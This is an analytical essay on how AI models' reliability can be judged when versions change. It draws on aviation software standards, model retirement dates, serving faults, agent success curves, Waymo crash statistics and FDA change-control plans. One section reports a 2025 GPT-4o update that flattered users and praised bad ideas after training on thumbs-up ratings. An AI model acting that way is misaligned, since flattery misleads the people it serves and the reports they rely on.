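DO-178C, aviation's software guidance, sets no numerical failure rate for software, so it largely avoids the question of how many hours of service on an old release still count. Littlewood and Strigini quote an earlier version, which said that the available methods of estimating such rates did not give trustworthy enough results. Developers instead follow prescribed practices for design, review and testing, which are stricter for more critical software. When they modify a program, they analyze which parts the change could affect and verify those parts again. They can offer service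 history as supporting evidence, but they must show that the earlier use was relevant and that the software was stable.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets a supplier rely on a component's operating record through its "proven in use" route. A change threatens this kind of argument more directly because the record is the main evidence. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues explain that under the generally recommended statistical methods, any change to the system or its use invalidates the earlier data. Even after a minor correction, the supplier could have to start accumulating operating hours again from zero.

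Aviation's approach is more practical for small changes, since verification of the unaffected parts still counts. But it doesn't give regulators an estimate of how often the modified program will fail. Littlewood and Strigini consider this inadequate for systems that need extremely low failure rates. Others defend the guidance on the grounds that regulators should not demand a failure rate that nobody can demonstrate.

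### Recent work on evidence after a change

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, looked for a way to keep some of the old evidence rather than all or none of it. In their example, a self-driving car had operated without failure in winter and then moved to summer conditions, and an assessor was 90 percent confident that summer was no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones.

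That exchange rate of roughly eight to one depends on the chosen beliefs and applies to a change in the environment while the software stays the same. The researchers left software updates to future work. A lower rate may be appropriate for a new release, because it can contain new faults. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related work on vehicles that keep changing. That work combines the operating record from before a change with confidence that the software is fault-free. The old record helps most when there is little data from after the change.

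*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates worst-case probabilities that software will keep operating without failure. For an operator deciding whether to keep using a release, these probabilities are more directly useful than a limit on the release's average failure probability.

An operator can also limit the harm from a bad release by introducing it gradually. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose using safe operation at a small scale to justify each expansion. If an airline installs a release on ten aircraft that each make six flights a day, they will make 1,800 flights in 30 days. A fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 flights has an 83 percent chance of appearing in that time, but one that causes a failure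 once in 100,000 flights has a 2 percent chance.

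## How AI models in service change

An airline normally knows which software version its aircraft are running. Users of an AI model often don't know which version they are using, because the developer runs the model on its own servers and can change it at any time, sometimes without renaming it.

The core of a language model is its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Like other software, the weights don't wear out, but most of the other changes seen in aircraft have a counterpart in AI models.

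| Change in aircraft | Counterpart in AI models |
|---|---|
| Parts wear out | None in the weights, but facts learned in training go out of date |
| Some units are weaker than others | Copies are identical, but the servers that run them may differ |
| The manufacturer modifies a design | The developer retrains the model, rewrites its standing instructions or gives it new tools |
| Mechanics make mistakes | Engineers change a setting by accident or add a fault to the serving software |
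| Aircraft move to other routes | New people use the model, or the same people give it harder work |

The factor in the last row can alter a failure rate even if the model stays the same. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped automatically passing some questions from its fast setting to a slower reasoning setting for subscribers on two plans, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. That probably left the fast setting with more hard questions, which could raise its failure rate, just as more approaches to high airports would raise the navigation program's.

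### How long a version stays in service

OpenAI offers its models in ChatGPT and through an API, which lets other companies' programs use them. It withdraws models from ChatGPT much sooner than from the API. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) and OpenAI's list of planned API shutdowns.

| Model | Released | Leaves ChatGPT | Leaves the API |
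|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | February 2026, after 6 months | December 2026, after 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | March 2026, after 4 months | April 2027, after 17 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | June 2026, after 6 months | No date announced |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | October 2026, after 6 months | No date announced |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | December 2026, after 5 months | No date announced |

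MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026) reported the launch in late April, and Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that the model would leave ChatGPT on 14 October. OpenAI's release notes for October have no entry confirming the removal, but it probably went ahead, because by late November OpenAI was already setting a retirement date for the next model, GPT-5.6. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes the company's policy of retiring models that are "two generations back", which frees computers for newer ones.

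Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the retirement date of each Claude model version. Eleven versions with a 2024 or 2025 date in their names have retired or are scheduled to retire. Their median time in service, measured from the date in the name, is 14 months, with a range of 12 to 25. The median is about 16 months for the six versions from 2024 and 13 for the five from 2025. This comparison probably exaggerates the drop, because the longest-lived versions from 2025 haven't retired yet. Claude Haiku 4.5, dated October 2025, was still in service a year later, so it is a censored observation.

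The model that paying users get in ChatGPT's main Chat tab changes even faster. OpenAI updated it on 6 August 2026, introduced GPT-6 on 7 October, 62 days later, and had begun rolling out GPT-6.2 by 24 November, at most 48 days after that.

A small operator can't learn much about a model's failure rate in 48 days. If a company gives a model 100 tasks a day and sees no failures in that time, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,600 tasks. If it saw none over the 14 months that a typical Claude version is in service, the limit would be about 1 in 14,000. OpenAI sees vastly more use, but having more users doesn't show how a model performs at times of year when it isn't in service. GPT-5.5 arrived in ChatGPT just after the April deadline for US tax returns and was due to leave before the next filing season, so its record there would contain few questions from people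 rushing to file.

Retiring a model also makes old records harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons, though it has committed to preserving the weights. An operator who suspects that a retired version behaved differently from its successor usually can't run the old one to find out.

### Fixed names and moving names

A developer can pin a version by requesting its dated name, such as claude-opus-4-1-20250805 or gpt-5-2025-08-07. Other names point to whichever model the company chooses. CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5* reports that OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to developers as "chat-latest". A program that requests "chat-latest" can get a different model from one day to the next without any change in its own code.

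The name without a date is more ambiguous. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after OpenAI shut down the dated version behind it, and what it would then point to. OpenAI's current list gives both names the same shutdown date in December 2026, so "gpt-5-mini" is due to stop working at the same time as the dated version.

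ChatGPT users have less control because they choose from a menu rather than specifying a model by its dated name. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, ShaggyBeats complained that reasoning options that had run on GPT-5.5 now ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A reply confirmed the change, citing OpenAI's help pages. Anyone who logged failures only under "Medium" would have unknowingly combined those of two models.

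Even a precise model name can cover two versions. When OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) described the result as more reliable with facts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) notes that only the Chat experience received the retuned version. Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and for programming, kept the earlier one. In November, the name GPT-6.2 Sol also covered two versions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 57 points on its index, but unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) points out that the firm had tested the API version, not the one in Chat.

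Pinning also works only until the provider retires the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialized variants and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises 60 days. The operator then has to move to another model, which can itself cause failures. For example, many older programs set a "temperature", which controls the randomness of each answer. On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic's API rejects any request with a temperature other than the default. A program that had worked for two years would fail on every such request until someone edited it, however good the new model was.

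### Changes that nobody intended

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI said in its release notes that the update made the model better at saving memories and solving science and math problems. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI blamed a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. Similarly, an engine maker that counted only shutdowns would miss an oil leak caused by a modification.

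Automated monitoring worked better a few weeks later, when the problem was one OpenAI already tracked. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an updated version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but monitoring detected a rise in content flags, which mark possibly unsafe material.

Anthropic's case is the clearest evidence that fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behavior. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the software that ran its models:

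- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer documents. The fault affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers made it worse, and it reached 16 percent in the worst hour two days later.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.
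- Also from 25 August, new code for choosing each next word exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 until 4 September.

Users noticed Claude's decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The company said the tests had missed it partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also caused different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another.

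An average failure rate would have been little help in finding the fault. If Claude normally failed on 5 percent of requests and the wrong servers doubled that rate, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests would raise the overall rate to 5.04 percent. Anthropic would need more than 4 million graded answers from before the fault and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 16 percent misrouted, the overall rate would be 5.8 percent, and about 12,500 answers from each period would be enough. But when a user's request reached a wrong server, follow-up questions were likely to go there too, so a few people had much worse service than average. Sorting failures by server would have revealed the fault sooner, much as sorting by serial number exposed the bad batch of fuel pumps.

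The best-documented case from 2026 resembles a maintenance error. On 10 January OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at its Standard and Light settings, because users seemed to prefer faster answers. The change also accidentally reduced thinking time at the Extended setting. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February and did not explain how it had found the mistake. People presumably chose Extended for their hardest questions, and for 25 days they got less thinking than before under the same model name and setting label.

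All these cases come from companies that found a problem and disclosed it. The problems lasted from a few days to about a month, but these durations are a poor guide to how long an unnoticed change might last.

### The 2023 study of drift in ChatGPT

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, made this subject well known. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models and initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 percent. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52 to 10 percent.

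The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100 percent and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero, though neither had tested any number. After Chen and colleagues added numbers that were not prime, the fall was still large, from 84 to 51 percent. The programming result came largely from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, which might itself be perfectly good.

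The critics' main point was correct: a change in behavior is not the same as a loss of ability. But either can cause problems for an operator. The formatting marks were harmless to someone reading the answer on a screen, but they caused failures for a company whose software ran the answer directly, and the failure rate there really had jumped. Both versions were retired long ago, so the study is now useful mostly as a lesson in choosing what to measure.

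### Failure within one long task

Hazard has a second meaning for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In this sense, age means how far the agent has got through the task rather than how long the model has been in service.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He used data from METR, an organization that measures AI agents on tasks of different lengths, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of the task, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

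*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 6 percent of four-hour tasks. High reliability is possible only on much shorter work. The same agent would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds.

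Ord proposed that a long task is a chain of smaller ones and fails if any of them fails. He considered the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and noted that the success rate of METR's human testers fell more slowly with task length than his model predicted.

METR's later figures allow a rough check. It publishes the task length at which each model succeeds 50 percent of the time and the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. With a constant hazard the second should always be 32 percent of the first. If success follows a Weibull curve instead, the two lengths determine its shape:

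β = ln(ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) / ln(*t*₈₀ / *t*₅₀)

The next table applies this to three models from 2025, using the figures METR first published for each. Newer agents can handle much longer tasks.

| Model | 50% length | 80% length | 80% length if the hazard were constant | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 0.67 |
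| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.48 |

All three values of β are below 1, which means the hazard falls over time, and a constant hazard fits each successive model less well. Ord's formula would have overestimated Opus 4.5's success on short tasks and underestimated it on very long ones.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reads both lengths off a smooth curve fitted to the results, whose shape guarantees a falling hazard at long lengths. The estimates are also very uncertain. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5's 50 percent length ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. A proper comparison of the Weibull and constant-hazard models would require fitting both to the individual task results.

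A falling curve doesn't necessarily mean that agents become safer during a task, either. METR's tasks differ in difficulty, so the curve may fall for the same reason the failure rate fell in Proschan's pooled air-conditioner data. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the rest. The combined hazard would start at 0.38 per hour and drop to 0.12 by the fourth hour, even though the hazard on each task was constant.

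A more direct test follows one agent through one task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers. At each step, the models had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. They needed no plan and no outside knowledge, so any failure was a failure of execution. Accuracy at each step fell as the task went on, so the hazard rose.

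The models' own earlier mistakes were part of the cause. When the researchers put more errors into the record of previous steps, the models made more errors at the next one. Larger models were also affected, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the effect. Most current agents do reason first, which limits how far the result applies to them. The task, adding numbers, also differs from software work, where an agent can run a test, see that something is broken and go back.

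The two findings are compatible because the hazard can rise within a task while the curve across tasks falls. An operator choosing what to delegate is safer relying on the success rate for its own tasks at each length than on either model.

### From one task to months of service

How the hazard changes within a task doesn't predict how the failure rate will change over months, because each new task normally starts with a blank record, like a socket that gets a new part. Even if the hazard rises steeply within every task, the number of failures per 1,000 tasks will stay the same from January to June as long as the model version and the mix of tasks don't change.

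The mix of task lengths may well change, because people tend to give longer jobs to an agent they have come to trust. An agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of four hours fails on 16 percent of one-hour tasks and 29 percent of two-hour tasks. If an operator's tasks grew from one hour to two over a year, failures per task would nearly double, and the operator could easily blame a change in the model. Recording the length of each task would prevent that mistake, as recording flight length does for engines.

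Agents that never start afresh may be an exception. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI began offering "dots", agents that have their own cloud computers and keep working between conversations. If such an agent builds on its old notes and files, an early mistake could affect its work weeks later. Its failure rate might then rise as it ages, even if the weights, tools and users stayed the same. Clearing its memory would be something like an overhaul, but might remove useful information along with the errors. Dots are too new to know whether this happens in practice.

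## What a record from earlier AI versions says about the next one

An operator can learn a lot about an AI model while the version and the mix of tasks stay the same. When the developer releases a new version, much of that knowledge may no longer apply. The number of earlier versions that worked well can then matter more than how often people used each one.

### What a billion uses can measure

Suppose a version has had *n* independent uses without a failure. If its failure probability per use is *p*, the chance of that record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/*n*, so a billion uses without a failure give a limit of about 3 in a billion.

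If the true probability of failure is one in a million, a billion uses will produce about 1,000 failures, and the estimated rate will have a standard error of about 3 percent. If the true probability is one in ten billion, there is a 90 percent chance of no failures, in which case the upper limit would be 30 times the true value.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats whether a program's uses are independent as a central question in this kind of assessment. If a billion uses of an AI model consist of a million different requests, each repeated a thousand times with the same result, the evidence is closer to that from a million uses, and the limit on the failure rate rises to 3 in a million. Somebody also has to notice and report the failures. If users report only one failure in 100, a billion uses without a report give a limit of 3 in 10 million.

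### Ten good versions

To forecast the next version, an operator has to treat the past versions as the sample. Call a version unsound if its failure probability is above some limit chosen in advance. If *k* past versions were all sound, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of unsound versions that the developer produces is

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

The last column below uses the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a developer's past programs, for an assessor with no initial opinion.

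| Past versions, all sound | Upper limit on the unsound share | Chance that the next is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 20 | 14% | 5% |
| 50 | 6% | 2% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.3% |

Even if we know that ten of a developer's versions were sound, we can't rule out that a quarter of its versions are unsound. More use of those ten would not lower that figure, because we have already counted all ten as sound.

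The calculation also assumes that the versions are exchangeable, meaning that the next one resembles the earlier ones as closely as they resemble one another. The count has to include versions the developer withdrew, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o update that flattered users, because leaving out the bad ones would make any developer look reliable.

The most doubtful assumption is probably that an unsound version would have failed while in use. If a company gives each version 100 tasks a day for 60 days, an unsound version that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks has only a 45 percent chance of failing at all in that time. After ten versions without a failure, the upper limit on the share of versions that are unsound is therefore 57 percent instead of 26 percent.

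Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, worked out how the number of past programs and the amount of testing combine. In their example, an assessor starts with a 5 percent doubt that at least 90 percent of a developer's programs are free of faults. Every past program then passes all its tests. The table shows the largest doubt that could remain, depending on how often a faulty program fails.

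| Past programs | Tests of each | Doubt left if faulty programs fail once in 1,000 tests | Doubt left if they fail once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.3% |

If faulty programs fail once in 1,000 tests, 10,000 tests will almost certainly expose them, so only testing more programs can reduce the remaining doubt. If they fail once in a million, testing 50 programs 10,000 times each barely reduces the doubt, and testing ten programs for longer helps more. Zhao and colleagues call the example unrealistically simple. No language model is likely to be free of faults either, but the same reasoning applies to any fixed standard of soundness.

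### The case for continuity

The version count treats each release as a fresh draw from the developer's process and leaves out how much it shares with the previous one. Littlewood and Strigini describe stepwise evolution as a better basis for trust in conventional engineering. Designers change as little as possible in a trusted product and focus on its weakest parts. If tests show that the new parts are better than the old ones, the whole product has probably improved.

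AI developers can make a similar argument. They often reuse training methods and data from one version to the next. They can run regression tests, which check that a new version still handles tasks the old one handled correctly, and release the new version to a few users first. If these checks stay the same, they should keep stopping the same kinds of bad versions from reaching all users.

Gradual release can produce evidence much faster for a popular AI model than for an engine. If a developer handles a billion requests a day and sends 1 percent of them to a new version, that version gets 10 million uses on its first day. A fault that causes a failure once in a million uses would cause about ten failures that day. But gradual release helps only with failures that the developer is looking for, and OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update did not stop its release.

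Stepwise evolution is also harder to apply to a language model. An engine maker can point to the parts it has not changed, but retraining can alter any of a model's weights. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure the similarity of two programs or of the processes that produced them. A developer may call an update minor, but the operator can do little to check this except test the updated model.

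### The case against

A new version may have abilities the old one lacked. If an assistant that used to draft emails can now send them, it can send a confidential file to the wrong person. The old version's record contains no evidence about that risk, just as the record of earlier Boeing 737s contained none about MCAS, which they didn't have. People may also give a more capable model harder work or use it for new purposes.

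Even for familiar tasks, the effect of moving to a new version may be more uncertain than the old version's failure rate. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) argues that this is common when engineers carry data over to a modified system. Suppose an old version fails once in 1,000 tasks, and the operator knows this rate to within 3 percent. If the new version could fail anywhere from a third as often to three times as often, its failure rate could be between 0.33 and 3 per 1,000. Measuring the old rate ten times as precisely would hardly narrow that range.

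The paper recommends asking experts how much they expect reliability to change, instead of treating the old data as if they came from the new system. This reflects the uncertainty better, though the experts' estimates need to be checked against what happened after earlier updates.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) adds that an assessment can become invalid when the operator changes how it judges answers, as well as when the service or its users change. It recommends specifying in advance which changes will require a new assessment, and monitoring lightly between full tests.

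### How often updates break what worked

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured how many correct answers are lost when a model is updated. They compared five pairs of successive open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. On average the newer models scored 4 to 20 percentage points higher, but each got some questions wrong that its predecessor had answered correctly. For example, one new model chose the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, where its predecessor had correctly chosen the blue whale.

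The two programming tests were small. In the first, the older models had each solved 43 to 125 problems, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. In the second, the older models had solved 121 to 296 problems, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of those. Each update therefore lost at least 8 percent of the earlier solutions in the first test and at least 5.7 percent in the second.

On multiple-choice questions, the correct answers lost in the new version were mostly ones the old version had given with low confidence. This link was weak on programming problems, so an operator could not protect its most important tasks by checking only those where the old version had low confidence. The models were small by current standards and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so larger models may lose fewer answers.

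Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, included commercial models. They gave every model the same instructions to grade how well a passage answered a search query, from 0 to 3, and counted a grade as correct only if it exactly matched a human's. In the table, accuracy is a simple average over two sets of queries, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

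| Update | Accuracy before and after | Correct grades lost, as a share of all grades | Share of the old model's correct grades lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 58%, 37% | 28.0% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 59%, 46% | 22.6% | 38% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23%, 38% | 6.7% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53%, 58% | 5.7% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 48%, 49% | 2.3% | 5% |

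Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0 percent as a share of the grades that GPT-4o mini got right. That can't be correct, because 28 percent of 58 is only 16 points and accuracy fell by 21 points. Their figures are consistent only as shares of all grades, which means that GPT-5 mini got wrong nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o mini got right.

With a second set of instructions, which broke each judgment into separate questions, the same update slightly improved accuracy, so the first result doesn't show that GPT-5 mini was a worse model in general. The first set may have suited the older model better. But an operator that had tested only the first set before changing the model would have had far more failures than it would have expected from its records.

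The smallest loss in the table, between Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, came from the last of several updates within about three and a half months. This fits the argument that small updates preserve more of the old behavior, though the evidence covers only one model family and one kind of task. Even with a 5 percent loss, the new version would fail about 5 of every 100 tasks that an operator had already checked.

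### Waymo's combined mileage

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has a much longer public safety record than most AI systems. It reports about 221 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, with separate totals for five metropolitan areas. It also reports 47 fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 94 percent reduction. Those figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers.

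Those miles cover years of driving, so the 94 percent is an average over all the software releases the cars used in that time. The percentage has risen as the miles accumulated. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 85 percent for a study of about 57 million miles, and Waymo later reported 92 percent at 170 million. The last two columns below are rough estimates that apply the latest human crash rate to the earlier totals.

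| Miles so far | Reported reduction | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 million | 85% | 13 | 2 |
| 170 million | 92% | 39 | 3 |
| 221 million | 94% | 50 | 3 |

Newer software releases may well be safer, as the rising percentages suggest, but three crashes are too few to show it. Even if Waymo's crash rate had been constant throughout, there would be a 16 percent chance that at least two of the three crashes fell in the first 57 million miles. Waymo also updates its methods along with its data, which can shift the percentages slightly (Waymo, 2025).

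The combined record is even less useful for judging the latest release. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week when it reported the 170-million-mile figure. At the average rate implied by the table, a new release would have about 0.05 serious-injury crashes in its first week. Even a release ten times as dangerous would have a 58 percent chance of no such crashes that week, and a single crash would lower the combined figure only from 94 to 92 percent.

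Less serious crashes provide faster evidence. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, estimates that Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. At that rate, 4 million miles a week would produce about 20 such crashes in four weeks. A release that doubled the rate would produce about 40, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. However, a release could have fewer minor crashes and more severe ones.

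The IIHS estimate is about whether the cars crash less often than people, not whether one release is safer than the last. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and people have, without using mileage. Its method could also help compare releases whose mileage is unknown, since it might show that one had an unusual share of its crashes at intersections. It could not detect a release that doubled every kind of crash, because the share of each kind would stay the same.

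Reliability researchers Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list software updates and retraining among the changes that make a vehicle's past record uncertain evidence about its future. Even in their winter-to-summer example, where the software stayed the same, each extra stretch of winter driving added less confidence than the one before.

In addition to accumulated miles, Waymo relies on a formal safety review of its driving system before deployment on public roads (Waymo, 2026). If the company also published the number of releases, with the miles and crashes for each, outsiders could apply the version count. Without those figures, they cannot tell whether the 221 million miles came from a few long-lived releases or dozens of short-lived ones.

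### The FDA's plans for changing medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers set limits on future updates before they make them. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices whose software includes AI. A manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes in that plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other modifications may still require a new application.

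Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of such a plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects. For example, a plan for software that finds strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, but not extending the software to detect tumors.

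This relies on conditions agreed in advance instead of a long service record, as the early approval of the Boeing 777 did. It also gives more reason to expect continuity between versions, because versions produced under one plan should resemble each other more than versions whose makers could change anything.

The protection a plan gives depends on its tests. Suppose the stroke software misses 5 percent of strokes, and the plan accepts an update if it misses no more than 20 of 300 test cases. An update with a true miss rate of 8 percent would have about a 23 percent chance of passing. Small losses can also add up if the manufacturer compares each version only with the one before. Five updates that each miss one more stroke in 100 would double the original miss rate. The plan should therefore also require a comparison with the version that the FDA first reviewed.

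A general-purpose language model is harder to fit into such a plan. Its developer usually wants a new version to do things the old one could not, and nobody can list all the uses in advance. A company that uses the model for one narrow job could still write its own plan, with a fixed set of test tasks and a rule for rejecting an update.

### The cost of freezing a version

An operator could avoid this problem by keeping the same version. Every use would then add to a record that still applied, but the version's known faults would remain and its information would go out of date. An attacker who found a way to misuse it could also keep doing so.

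Keeping an old version also means giving up the answers that only its successor gets right. In Yu and colleagues' test, going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would recover the 6.7 percent of grades that the update had made wrong, but lose the 21.8 percent that only the newer model got right.

Sheng and Lu tried a compromise, sending the 10 percent of requests that seemed most likely to go wrong back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net benefit, of 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the old model's mistakes largely offset the errors it fixed.

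Because providers retire old versions, an operator that skips three updates will eventually have to accept all their changes at once. The case for continuity depended on small changes between versions, but this combined change is large.

A short trial of a new version can be better than keeping the old one or switching immediately. Suppose the old version fails once per 1,000 tasks. The new one has a 90 percent chance of failing half as often and a 10 percent chance of failing ten times as often. In the trial, the operator goes back to the old version if the new one fails four or more times in 1,000 tasks.

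| Policy | Expected failures in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 100 |
| Switch at once | 145 |
| Try the new version on 1,000 tasks first | 57 |

Switching at once is the worst choice here, even though the new version is probably better. The trial does well because it detects a bad version about 99 percent of the time and leads to only about ten failures when it does.

That advantage depends on the bad version failing often. If it instead caused one extra failure in every 10,000 tasks, and that failure did as much harm as 100 ordinary ones, its average harm would be similar, but the trial would have a 90 percent chance of missing the problem.
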